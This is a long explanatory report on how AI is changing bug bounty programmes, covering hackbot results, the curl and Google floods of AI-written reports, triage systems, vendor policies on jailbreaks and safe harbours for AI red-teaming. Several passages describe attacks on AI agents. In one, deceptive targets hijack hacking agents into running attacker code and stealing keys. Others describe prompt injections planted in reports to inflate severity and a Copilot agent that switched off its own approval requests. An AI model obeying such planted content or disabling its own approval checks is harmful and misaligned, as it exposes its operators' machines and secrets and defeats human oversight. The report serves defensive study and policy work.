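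In a five-month review in 2025, HackerOne counted more than 560 valid reports from hackbots. That was 49 percent of what the hackbots submitted, which implies a total of about 1,140 reports. If the platform received valid reports at its usual rate of 84,900 a year, hackbots supplied about 1.6 percent of the valid reports in that period.

The hackbots mostly found flaws that scanners already look for, such as reflected cross-site scripting, in which a website repeats part of a visitor's request in a way that lets an attacker run code in the visitor's browser. Somebody had to spend time rejecting the other half of their reports. But human hackers also submit many reports that earn nothing, and HackerOne didn't publish the human rate alongside the hackbots' 49 percent.

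These figures are more than a year old, and the models behind them have been overtaken several times, but they are still a useful starting point. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites the AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Length here means the time an expert would need for the task. At that pace it would grow almost sixfold in a year, and the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the trend.

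### The flaws that AI discovers

In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group examined public records of vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026 for signs of what AI finds. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the flaws Google's analysts identified as probably discovered by AI let an attacker remotely run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of the others. The analysts rated 39 percent of the probable AI discoveries as low risk, compared with 69 percent of the rest.

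Google's analysts think this difference largely reflects where research teams point their agents, which is often at critical infrastructure. It doesn't mean that AI is better than people at finding serious flaws. Suppose that 60 percent of flaws in critical systems allow remote code execution, and 20 percent of flaws elsewhere do. If three-quarters of AI discoveries but only 15 percent of the others come from critical systems, the rates will be 50 percent for AI and 26 percent for the others, even if people and AI are equally good at finding every kind of flaw.

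The count of AI discoveries is also incomplete. Public records have no standard label for them, and cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without registering them. Attackers can use these discoveries too. After an agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, criminals exploited it within four days of its publication.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to find flaws in the JavaScript engine of its Chrome browser: a fuzzer, which generates huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, and BigSleep, which uses a language model. Over six months BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25 percent. Further experiments put the overlap nearer 60 percent, but each tool still found flaws that the other missed.

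This supports half of Sprague's argument, that running more copies of the same model is no substitute for variety, but here the variety came from older software, not a person. A company worried about its model's blind spots could add a fuzzer or a different model before paying a crowd.

### The case that agents will replace most bounty hunting

An agent can replace most hackers by finding the common bugs before they do, even if the best hackers are still better than it is. A company can run an agent on every new version of its product before release, and the agent keeps searching even when the odds of a bounty are poor. Hackers would then compete for the remaining flaws. If agents found 80 of every 100 flaws before release, bounties would have to rise fivefold to keep hackers' total income the same.

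Cross-site scripting, a common type of bug, accounted for nearly a sixth of the valid reports HackerOne recorded in the year to June 2025. The 13,197 reports were 14 percent fewer than the year before, and total rewards for them fell by 7 percent. Safer programming tools may explain some of the decline, but these are also the bugs that hackbots were best at finding.

The latest results make this case much stronger. In 2025 agents did well at finding flaws that a scanner might catch. By late 2026 they were finding unknown flaws in a major database and breaking into a network with no planted way in, for less than many programmes pay for one bug. Sprague, who has good reason to defend the crowd, concedes to Zorz that it will become harder to earn money from routine findings, and declines to say how long people will keep their advantage in other work.

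The argument's main omission is the supply of flaws. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. If AI-assisted programmers create new bugs as fast as agents can find them, there may be plenty of work for human hackers too. The figures for the Astra models also come from single tasks with a clear end. A bounty hunter has to choose among hundreds of programmes, follow each one's rules and persuade a stranger that a bug matters. YesWeHack's test in October suggests that public agents still struggle with the full sequence.

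### Flaws that depend on what a process is for

Those who expect human hackers to keep an edge over AI agents point to flaws in business processes. For example, an airline might give passengers a voucher when their flight is delayed, and also let them cancel the delayed flight for a full refund. A passenger who claims the voucher and then cancels keeps both. Every request is legitimate, the server works as programmed, nothing crashes, and no one else's data is exposed. To call this a flaw, a tester has to know whether the airline meant to let passengers keep both.

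An agent that checks its guesses against the server's replies can't tell whether the airline intended the result, because the reply looks the same either way. People who have bought tickets, argued with customer service or worked in a refunds department have a better idea of what the airline probably meant, and they can also ask the airline.

The tests above neither contradict nor confirm this, since none of them measured how well people or agents find flaws of this kind. In Zero Energy, Irregular's challenges and Hack The Box's contests, the agent was told what would count as success. The main evidence that AI is weak at finding such flaws is the opinion of hackers surveyed in 2025, who had tried older models and had a stake in the answer.

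Company insiders may also have more of an edge than outside hackers. Companies often write down their intentions in refund policies, design documents and staff training. A company can give these to its own agent, which would then have more information about the process than any independent researcher. Outsiders would keep an advantage mainly where the intention is unwritten or the policy has a gap.

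A fair test would give hackers and current agents the same documents and the same number of hours to search several products with known process flaws, then compare how many each found. Until someone runs that test, the most reasonable guess is that agents will take over most searches in which a program can verify success. It is uncertain how much bounty work would remain, because nobody has published a good estimate of how many flaws a program can't verify.

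The companies in this debate sell AI, human skill or both. XBOW sells agents, while HackerOne sells access to human hackers, along with an AI system that helps clients handle reports. YesWeHack's *They said AI would kill Bug Bounty. The data says otherwise* (2026) defends crowdsourced hacking, but YesWeHack also offers Agentic Pentest, whose findings clients can manage alongside those from human hackers. Hack The Box teaches hands-on skill, which its chief executive concludes is becoming more important. OpenAI benefits commercially if its models seem capable, though a finding that they are dangerous also brings closer scrutiny.

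### Bugs in AI software and flaws in models

All these tests concern ordinary software, but agents can also find ordinary bugs in AI products. Google's analysts counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Half of the 2026 vulnerabilities were in frameworks for building agents. During the *AgentCyberRange* tests, GPT-5.5 unexpectedly found an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. The flaw let an attacker write files where they shouldn't be able to.

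Success in these tests is weak evidence that agents can find flaws in AI models themselves, because a program can't easily judge whether a model's reply is harmful. Prompt injection against an agent is easier to search for automatically, because a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action.

Researchers have automated that search as well. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), an AI agent looks for attacks on products such as Claude Code and Codex. The researchers then try what it learned on new tasks, with one attempt each and no feedback, to test whether the method works beyond the cases it was developed on. They compare it with other automated methods but not with people, so the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 is still the best comparison of people and software at attacking models.

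### When the target attacks the hackbot

A hackbot has to read what its target sends back, including web pages, error messages and files, and the target's owner can write that material to manipulate the hackbot. A stranger can take over an AI office assistant by email in much the same way.

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Cracken, tested how far such an attack could go. They examined 12 popular open-source hacking agents with seven language models, and assumed that the attacker controlled only the target and knew nothing about the hacker or the agent. They kept the agents' default settings but switched on any optional protections.

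| What the attacker could do | Agents affected, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Run code where the agent does its work | 12 |
| Turn the agent against other targets | 12 |
| Steal keys or other secrets | 11 |
| Reach the operator's own machine | 10 |

Three of the agents ran directly on the operator's machine, so taking over the agent was enough to reach that machine. Most of the others ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain damage, but the sandbox had more access than it needed. The researchers could not reliably reach the operator's machine through two of the agents, including ARTEMIS, but they could steal ARTEMIS's keys to the language model.

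The attack worked almost every time, even against leading models of the time such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers built a deceptive target that led the agent to run their code in pursuit of its own goal. The attack contained none of the explicit instructions that prompt-injection filters look for. Training a model to ignore strangers' orders would not prevent this, because the agent was still trying to do what its operator had asked.

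Someone who takes over a bounty hunter's agent could gain access to any passwords, paid accounts and notes on unfixed flaws at several companies that are stored on the same computer. They could also use the agent to attack systems outside the programme's scope, and the first trace would lead to the bounty hunter. Ethical hackers mostly test companies that want their help, but a criminal may already have broken into one of those companies' servers.

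*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of such risks, recommends protecting the agent's stored memory and the messages between its parts as well as the model. Pasquini and colleagues go further and advise designers to assume that the model will act maliciously. The program around the model should then give it only the access it needs and keep it away from secrets and the operator's machine. A hacker can get some of this protection by running the agent on a separate, disposable computer, though the agent will still need a network connection and a way to reach the model.

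Defenders can also use this weakness. Pasquini and colleagues released a free tool, BlackSea, that uses deception against AI agents attacking a computer. A company that installs BlackSea on systems covered by its bounty programme would need to make sure that the tool doesn't also catch invited hackers.

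## The rise in AI-written bug reports and how programmes responded

A person with a chatbot can produce a convincing vulnerability report in minutes, and a hackbot can send one that no human has read. Someone at the company still has to check whether the flaw exists. When hackers did all the work by hand, the effort of finding and describing a bug limited how many reports they sent. That limit has largely gone, and companies haven't hired engineers fast enough to check the extra reports.

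### What it costs to find the real flaws

Suppose an engineer spends an hour checking each report. If 20 percent of reports are valid, the engineer confirms one real flaw for every five hours of work. If only 5 percent are valid, it takes 20 hours. In general, if each report takes h hours to check and a share v of reports are valid, confirming a real flaw takes h / v hours on average.

In practice, the valid share usually falls because false reports arrive in addition to the valid ones. The programme's share would fall from 20 to 5 percent if it received another 3,000 false reports, and its staff would then work 4,000 hours to find the same 200 flaws.

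Elastic, which makes search and security software, estimates in its blog post *Agents vs. agents* that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. The company received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Checking them all at that rate would take 695 to 1,390 hours, which could occupy one and a half engineers full-time for the six months.

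An AI-written report costs far less to produce than to check. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the open-source program curl, quotes an example from the vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Having an engineer spend half an hour checking each one would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. A sensible company would start with the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as serious, but checking those alone would cost about $36,000.

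### Invented bugs at curl

Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, and Stenberg estimates that it has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. The project's bug bounty, which ran on HackerOne from 2019, led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. The share of submissions that reported real vulnerabilities used to be more than 15 percent, but it fell below 5 percent in 2025.

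Some reports were entirely invented. One that Stenberg shows in the talk named a nonexistent function and included a made-up crash record. A false report could still take a long time to disprove. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg explains that assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members.

But reports that AI had obviously made up were a minority of the bad ones. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that they made up about 20 percent of that year's submissions, while about 5 percent were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who submitted the other three-quarters, but had no way to count them.

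The project first tried to discourage careless reporters. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form. Three or four people answered honestly, and then reporters stopped admitting they had used AI. Bans failed because people could open new accounts the next day, but public shaming helped a little.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports fell substantially, but because both changes happened at once, Stenberg could not tell whether people had lost interest without the money or had not found the new form. Money probably did not fully explain the earlier flood of reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly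 over the previous year.

### Accurate reports in larger numbers

GitHub's reporting tools did not suit the project, so curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without a bounty. Reports then came in faster than ever, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, gives enough figures for a rough comparison:

| Period | Reports to curl | Share that were vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
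| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Two to four a week | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Curl was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share that were real vulnerabilities had at least tripled, so it was receiving at least six times as many real vulnerabilities. By the earlier formula, each one took less work to find, but the total work increased. The team also had to fix the flaws, write public advisories and work out when each bug had entered the code. Stenberg had been working 50-hour weeks before the surge in reports and described the pressure in May as unlike anything in the project's nearly 30 years.

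Stenberg, quoted in etn.se's *New problem*, attributes the improvement to better tools. Developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. By October, Stenberg (2026) could report in *ignore the slop* that invented findings had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent.

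Ending curl's bounty did not keep the number of reports down for long. It may have deterred some careless submitters, but the AI tools improved at about the same time, and the two effects can't be separated using curl's records.

Many of the new reports are duplicates. Several people run the same tools on the same code and submit detailed reports of the same bug, as one would expect if hackers who use the same few models search in similar ways. Each duplicate still takes time to identify.

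### Bugs that hurt nobody

AI tools are better at noticing that code does something wrong than at judging whether an attacker could use it. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 findings in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how the team classified them:

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
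| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team confirmed that the other 41 problems were real, but 36 of them, 80 percent of the batch, posed no security risk. In ordinary vulnerability reports earlier in 2026, that share was about 43 percent. The difference is partly because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a minor vulnerability.

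Most of these bugs had never affected a user. Stenberg complains that AI tools try combinations of curl's options that no real application would use, and that the people running the tools treat every small discrepancy as a vulnerability. But the curl project can't ignore minor flaws that are real vulnerabilities, because if it refuses to give one a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and someone else will assign it.

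Ignoring AI findings would also mean missing the occasional serious one. Anthropic had recently reported a high-severity flaw in curl, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 14 November 2026. As of May, the last flaw of that severity dated from October 2023. In early December the scanner sent another 25 findings, all of which it rated low severity. Curl already had 19 vulnerabilities to publish with its next release, and the team put off the new batch until after that release, according to his email of 5 December 2026.

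### Google's "vast majority"

Google's bounty for open-source software, launched in 2022, covers projects such as the programming language Go and pays between $100 and $31,337. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself, citing a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, writes that Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems used to build and distribute the software.

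Google had tried a smaller change in March, after seeing more reports of attacks that could not happen and of real bugs that did not matter for security. HWSW's Hungarian article *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát* (2026) reports that Google demanded stronger proof for its most important projects and stopped rewarding product flaws in its less important ones. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described this as a ban on AI-generated submissions, although the statement it quotes is a request for "higher-quality proof". The change did not prevent the freeze seven months later.

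Google's complaint may be compatible with curl's experience. About 15 percent of reports to curl in 2026 were vulnerabilities and about 43 percent were ordinary bugs. A programme that counts only vulnerabilities as valid would reject about 85 percent of those reports, even if almost none were invented. Google has not said how many of its invalid reports were false and how many were accurate but unimportant. Google also pays well, which may attract people who submit whatever a tool produces.

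Despite the freeze, Google expects its total rewards for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, SecurityWeek reports, although it has reduced some payouts for flaws in its Chrome browser. Smaller projects have fewer choices. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped accepting new reports because of the influx of AI-assisted research. Node.js, which relied on the fund, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, according to InfoWorld.

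### Real flaws waiting for repairs

HackerOne's backlog is a separate problem, since it contains only reports that triage staff have already accepted. It grew by 131 percent between 2024 and 2026. In a HackerOne survey of 111 security leaders at large organisations, 70 percent said confirmed findings were reaching them faster than their teams could fix them.

The backlog grew even as average resolution times fell, but those times are probably misleading. In a stable queue, the number of items waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. Over the two years, valid reports rose by about 18 percent, from 78,042 to 92,194, while the average resolution time fell from 135 to 62 days. If those figures described the whole queue, the backlog should have shrunk by almost half (1.18 × 62 ÷ 135 = 0.54), but it more than doubled. The likely reason is that the average includes only resolved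 reports. Companies may be fixing simple new flaws quickly while difficult old ones remain open.

Such a backlog can build up even when clients resolve almost as many reports as they receive. Suppose they start with 10,000 open reports, receive 85,000 valid ones a year and resolve 78,500. The annual shortfall is less than 8 percent of the valid reports received, but after two years they have 23,000 open reports, an increase of 130 percent.

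AI probably contributed to the inflow of reports. HackerOne says reports of flaws in source code, which language models can read in bulk, tripled in the latest year. But valid reports overall grew by only 18 percent in two years, so companies' limited capacity to fix flaws may explain more of the backlog than AI does. HackerOne has an interest in presenting the backlog as urgent because it sells services for checking and fixing flaws.

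Better triage doesn't help these companies, because they already know the flaws are real. Filtering out false reports faster could even lengthen the queue for repairs.

### Using AI to read the reports

Elastic's engineers were spending most of their triage time on reports they would eventually reject. The company built a system in which an AI model assesses each report in eight stages, which include checks on who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has the access it would give. In a second assessment, the model scores the report before it is given the first assessment's conclusions. If the two assessments reach fundamentally different conclusions, the report goes to an engineer. The system can also try to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes.

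The system rejects about 70 percent of reports at the analysis stage, and a typical report costs about $2 to process. An engineer still makes the final decision, so the savings depend on how much the analysis shortens the engineer's review. If it cut the average review from 45 minutes to 10, Elastic's 1,390 reports would take about 230 hours instead of more than 1,000.

The system agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85 percent of 764 old reports. On its own, this is weak evidence that the system judges reports well, because rejecting every report would have matched that rate if only 15 percent were valid.

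Elastic's tests on a smaller sample of 300 reports are more informative. After five rounds of adjustment, accuracy was 84 percent and precision was 68 percent, which presumably means that engineers had accepted 68 percent of the reports the system marked for acceptance. For a company that fears missing a serious flaw, the number of valid reports the system rejected matters more than the overall agreement rate. That number depends on the share of valid reports in the sample. If 25 of every 100 reports were valid, the system would have accepted 17 of them and wrongly rejected eight. If 20 were valid, it would have accepted only about eight and rejected 12.

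Elastic's system could make it harder for hackers to get unusual findings accepted. It requires stronger evidence for types of flaw that the company has seldom accepted, and in a test on all 3,300 of Elastic's past reports it was too strict with those about cross-site scripting. A report can also contain a prompt injection that instructs the model to raise the severity. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on the system, so it doesn't let the model post messages or access the password to the company's HackerOne account.

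Elastic has been using the system on new reports for several weeks but has not yet published its accuracy on them. The system runs on Elastic Workflows, a product the company sells.

### Reputation, private programmes and deposits

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, has put more of the burden on hackers. In May 2026, GitHub began to require a working demonstration of every flaw and replaced cash with branded merchandise for low-risk findings. It welcomed AI tools as long as a person had checked their output. In July, GitHub (2026) split its bounty into a public programme and a private one for hackers with a good record:

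| Severity | Public reward | Private reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub previously paid outsiders $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) calculates that public rewards fell by at least half at every severity. Hackers can qualify for the private programme with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Someone who qualifies with seven low-severity flaws earns $1,750 for them, while an established member would earn $7,000.

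Newcomers to the public programme can also make no more than four submissions until they meet HackerOne's threshold for the quality of their past reports. If one in five of a beginner's reports is valid, there is a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) that all four will fail. Someone who submits raw AI output can open another account and get four more attempts, as people did when curl banned them. The limit therefore works best against people who want to build a reputation under one name.

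There is some evidence that private programmes reduce the burden. Zrahia and colleagues found that, before mid-2021, private programmes on Bugcrowd received fewer duplicate and rejected reports than public ones. But Maillart and colleagues advised companies to recruit people who had never tested the product, and GitHub now offers those people a quarter to a third of what it pays its regulars. If outsiders respond as they did to the bounty cuts HackerOne studied, GitHub may lose a large share of their critical findings along with the low-quality reports.

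Another possibility is to make reporters pay a deposit, which the company returns if the report is valid. A hacker whose report has probability q of being valid can expect to gain

qB − (1 − q)D,

where B is the bounty and D the deposit, before counting the time spent. With a bounty of $500 and a deposit of $50, someone whose reports are valid 5 percent of the time loses an average of $22.50 on each. Someone who is right half the time gains $225. In theory, then, a small deposit deters careless reporters and barely affects careful ones.

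Stenberg considered an entry fee for curl but rejected it because international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and the fee would deter some people with real findings. A $50 deposit is also much harder for a student in Bangladesh to afford than for an engineer in California. Careful hackers could lose money on duplicates unless the company refunded those too, and a company that keeps the deposits has a reason to reject reports. Curl never tried charging, so its experience can't show whether the benefits would outweigh these problems.

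### Paying for repairs and sharing the work

Google suggests that hackers affected by its freeze try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for fixes moves some of the repair work to the finder and helps with both the backlog and the false reports. However, it excludes people who can break software but don't know it well enough to repair it, and it works only where outsiders can see and change the code.

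AI can also write patches, but engineers have to check them. Some of the patches with Anthropic's 45 findings were almost exactly right, but curl's developers more often had to write their own. In October, as AI-assisted contributions increased, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. In his *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg said he suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had made.

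The project made a more radical change that month, after receiving about ten reports a day for most of a week. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. Stenberg admits that the policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. But when several strangers with the same tools report the same bug, an attacker can probably find it too, so keeping it secret protects users less than it once did.

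Unlike GitHub's rules, this approach gives newcomers more to do. By 21 November 2026, curl had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record. In his *Daniel's week* email of that date, Stenberg credits the public reports with giving new contributors more places to start. The number of contributors was already rising before the policy, partly because AI helps people write code, so the policy doesn't account for all of the increase.

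Earlier in the year, curl had stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month of July, except from customers with paid support contracts (*curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg, 2026). In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team recovered its enthusiasm, no emergency occurred and no worried company bought a support contract. Stenberg adds that harm from the pause might still come to light. Other projects' security teams saw no slowdown that month, and in October curl published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release. A pause evidently gives staff a rest but doesn't reduce the number of flaws they eventually have to handle.

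### Whether programmes for AI products have the same problem

These cases mostly concern ordinary software, and companies have published little about the quality of the reports they receive on AI products. HackerOne's figures on AI flaws count only valid reports, so they can't show how many bad ones were submitted. Google handles reports of flaws in its AI products through a separate programme, which the freeze did not cover. This may be because the programme receives fewer bad reports, or just because it has more staff.

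GitHub often receives reports of cases where a user asks an AI tool to analyse a stranger's code or text, and the tool follows instructions hidden in it. GitHub says that these reports are often well written and technically accurate, but it generally rejects them because the user chose to trust the content. Some of GitHub's burden, like curl's, therefore comes from accurate reports of things it doesn't consider vulnerabilities.

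GitHub's reasoning is debatable, since people often ask an AI tool to examine unfamiliar code because they don't yet trust that code. The rule makes an exception for attacks that bypass a security control. The GitHub Copilot flaw that Rehberger reported in 2025 would probably still qualify, because the agent switched off its own requests for approval.

False reports about AI models can also be harder to disprove, because a real jailbreak that works only occasionally may fail dozens of times in a row. If the report is about harmful advice, an expert in the subject has to read the model's replies, and an AI tool can produce thousands of them.

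## Rules that decide what outsiders may test and report

Curl and GitHub turned away many accurate reports because the problems did not count as vulnerabilities under their rules. AI developers have more decisions to make about what counts, because a chatbot can fail in ways that are unrelated to security. Their rules affect which failures hackers look for and whether anyone hears about the ones they find.

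### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the public policies of 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI. They took the companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner, then searched the bounty platforms and each company's website for a way to report flaws. Ninety-six companies, or 36 percent, had no reporting channel. Forty percent ran a bug bounty and 16 percent ran a disclosure programme without payment. The other 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

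The researchers sorted the text of the 168 policies they found into 15 standard parts, such as scope and safe harbour. Only 48 companies, 18 percent of all those studied, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers took 422 passages from those 48 policies and labelled each by theme. Two of them labelled the same 100 passages separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One of them then labelled the rest alone.

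They also counted how often the policies put particular flaws in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false output) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small. Jailbreaks were in scope in three of the 11 mentions (27 percent), and most of the 264 companies had no stated position. Still, there was a clear difference between flaws that policies described by their effect on a system or its data, which companies usually accepted, and flaws described by what the model wrote, which they were much less willing to accept. A hacker who tricks a chatbot into revealing a stranger's booking should therefore probably report it as unauthorised access to data first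 and mention the trick second.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Piao and colleagues counted 115 companies with such policies, including Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection, although its policy didn't indicate that it would accept such a report. Only seven companies refused AI reports outright. One of them, Tripadvisor, wrote the earliest AI rule in the study, an exclusion dated December 2018.

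The policies are a poor match for the failures that reach the news. The researchers linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of these incidents, but only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on journalists, who are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a data leak that a company quietly fixed. The true share of these problems may be lower, but probably not by enough to explain the mismatch.

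### What the largest developers accept now

The study's data end in August 2025, and the main developers have since rewritten their rules. They now accept more attacks on agents but still exclude most jailbreaks from their open programmes.

| Developer | What its open programmes accept | Where jailbreaks go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws, hijacked agents, leaks of its proprietary information, ways around account controls | Private programmes for particular harms |
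| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | An email address, a public form for universal jailbreaks, or a programme by application |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or copy a model, among others | Reporting tools inside each product |

OpenAI's rules have changed the most. In 2025, Piao and colleagues listed it among the companies that directed reports of AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. Its March 2026 safety bounty now covers some of these problems. OpenAI may also reward a flaw outside the listed categories if the report shows a direct path to user harm and a specific fix. Getting a model to use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine doesn't qualify.

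Anthropic closed its separate disclosure programme in May and directed hackers to its public bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Under the current policy, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from the bounty but asks people to report them by email. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* also describes a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

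To earn money for a universal jailbreak, a hacker has to apply to a private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted hackers free access to a test version of the latest model and its safeguards. They may say that they take part, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. The closed disclosure programme was less restrictive. Anthropic encouraged hackers to report a flaw to every AI company it affected and promised never to restrict reports of similar flaws elsewhere. A universal jailbreak might work on a rival's model, so the stricter rule covers the flaws for which a warning to others could be most useful. Anthropic also has its strongest reason to keep these flaws secret, since a leaked method could help someone build a weapon.

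Google's rules evidently depend less on an attack's method than on whether it affects someone other than the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme that Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. But it includes attacks that change or leak a victim's data, and prompt injection is a common way to do both. Longpre and colleagues found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were in scope, with only content violations left out. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly accepted injections that changed a victim's account without the victim noticing.

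### What a tester risks

Suppose Ines tests whether the airline's chatbot will explain how to make a poison. She has to ask for something the model's developer forbids, which may itself break the terms she agreed to when she opened her account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how such terms can discourage people who only want to report a problem.

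The most likely penalty is losing the account. The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had found what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem", without warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions can soon add up to hundreds of dollars. A university researcher may lose more, because other projects often depend on the same account. The researchers could find an appeals process at only three of the seven companies in the paper.

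Longpre and colleagues provide only weak evidence of how often companies ban researchers. They drew on their own experience and informal talks with colleagues, and withheld most details to protect people's identities. They also noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But they spoke only to people who had gone ahead with their research, so they may have missed those the rules frightened off.

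In the United States, a company could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil cases against someone who enters a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access allowed. It is unclear how this applies to a customer who persuades a model to act against its training. OpenAI made a related argument when the New York Times sued it over copyright. It asked the court to dismiss the case, partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. That argument is unlikely to reassure hackers who report bugs, even though their work is very different from a newspaper gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

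Copyright law creates another risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. This was enough of an obstacle that security researchers sought an exemption, and others have petitioned for one that would cover research on bias in generative AI.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge people for doing security research in good faith. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*) that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who checks whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, for example, isn't looking for a security flaw. Some images are also illegal to generate for any purpose, so no promise from a company could protect someone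 who generated them.

These risks influence which models people test. In 2024, much independent work focused on Meta's Llama models, which people could download and attack on their own computers without risking a ban. A model may therefore have many published jailbreaks simply because it was the safest to study. The researchers also reported that people sometimes chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones because they were unsure how companies would react.

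### A promise not to sue or ban

The 2024 paper proposed that developers make two promises to people who test in good faith. Under the legal safe harbour, the developer would treat the research as authorised, waive any terms that forbid it, and not sue. If someone else sued, the developer would say publicly that the research was done in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and it would hear appeals and restore any accounts it had suspended by mistake.

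In return, testers would follow much the same rules Ines followed on the airline's website and keep the details of a flaw private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The hardest question was who decides whether someone acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves, so a tester who embarrassed them could not be sure of protection. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to stop being the sole judges of this. Their draft soon prompted OpenAI to extend its safe harbour to academic research on model safety.

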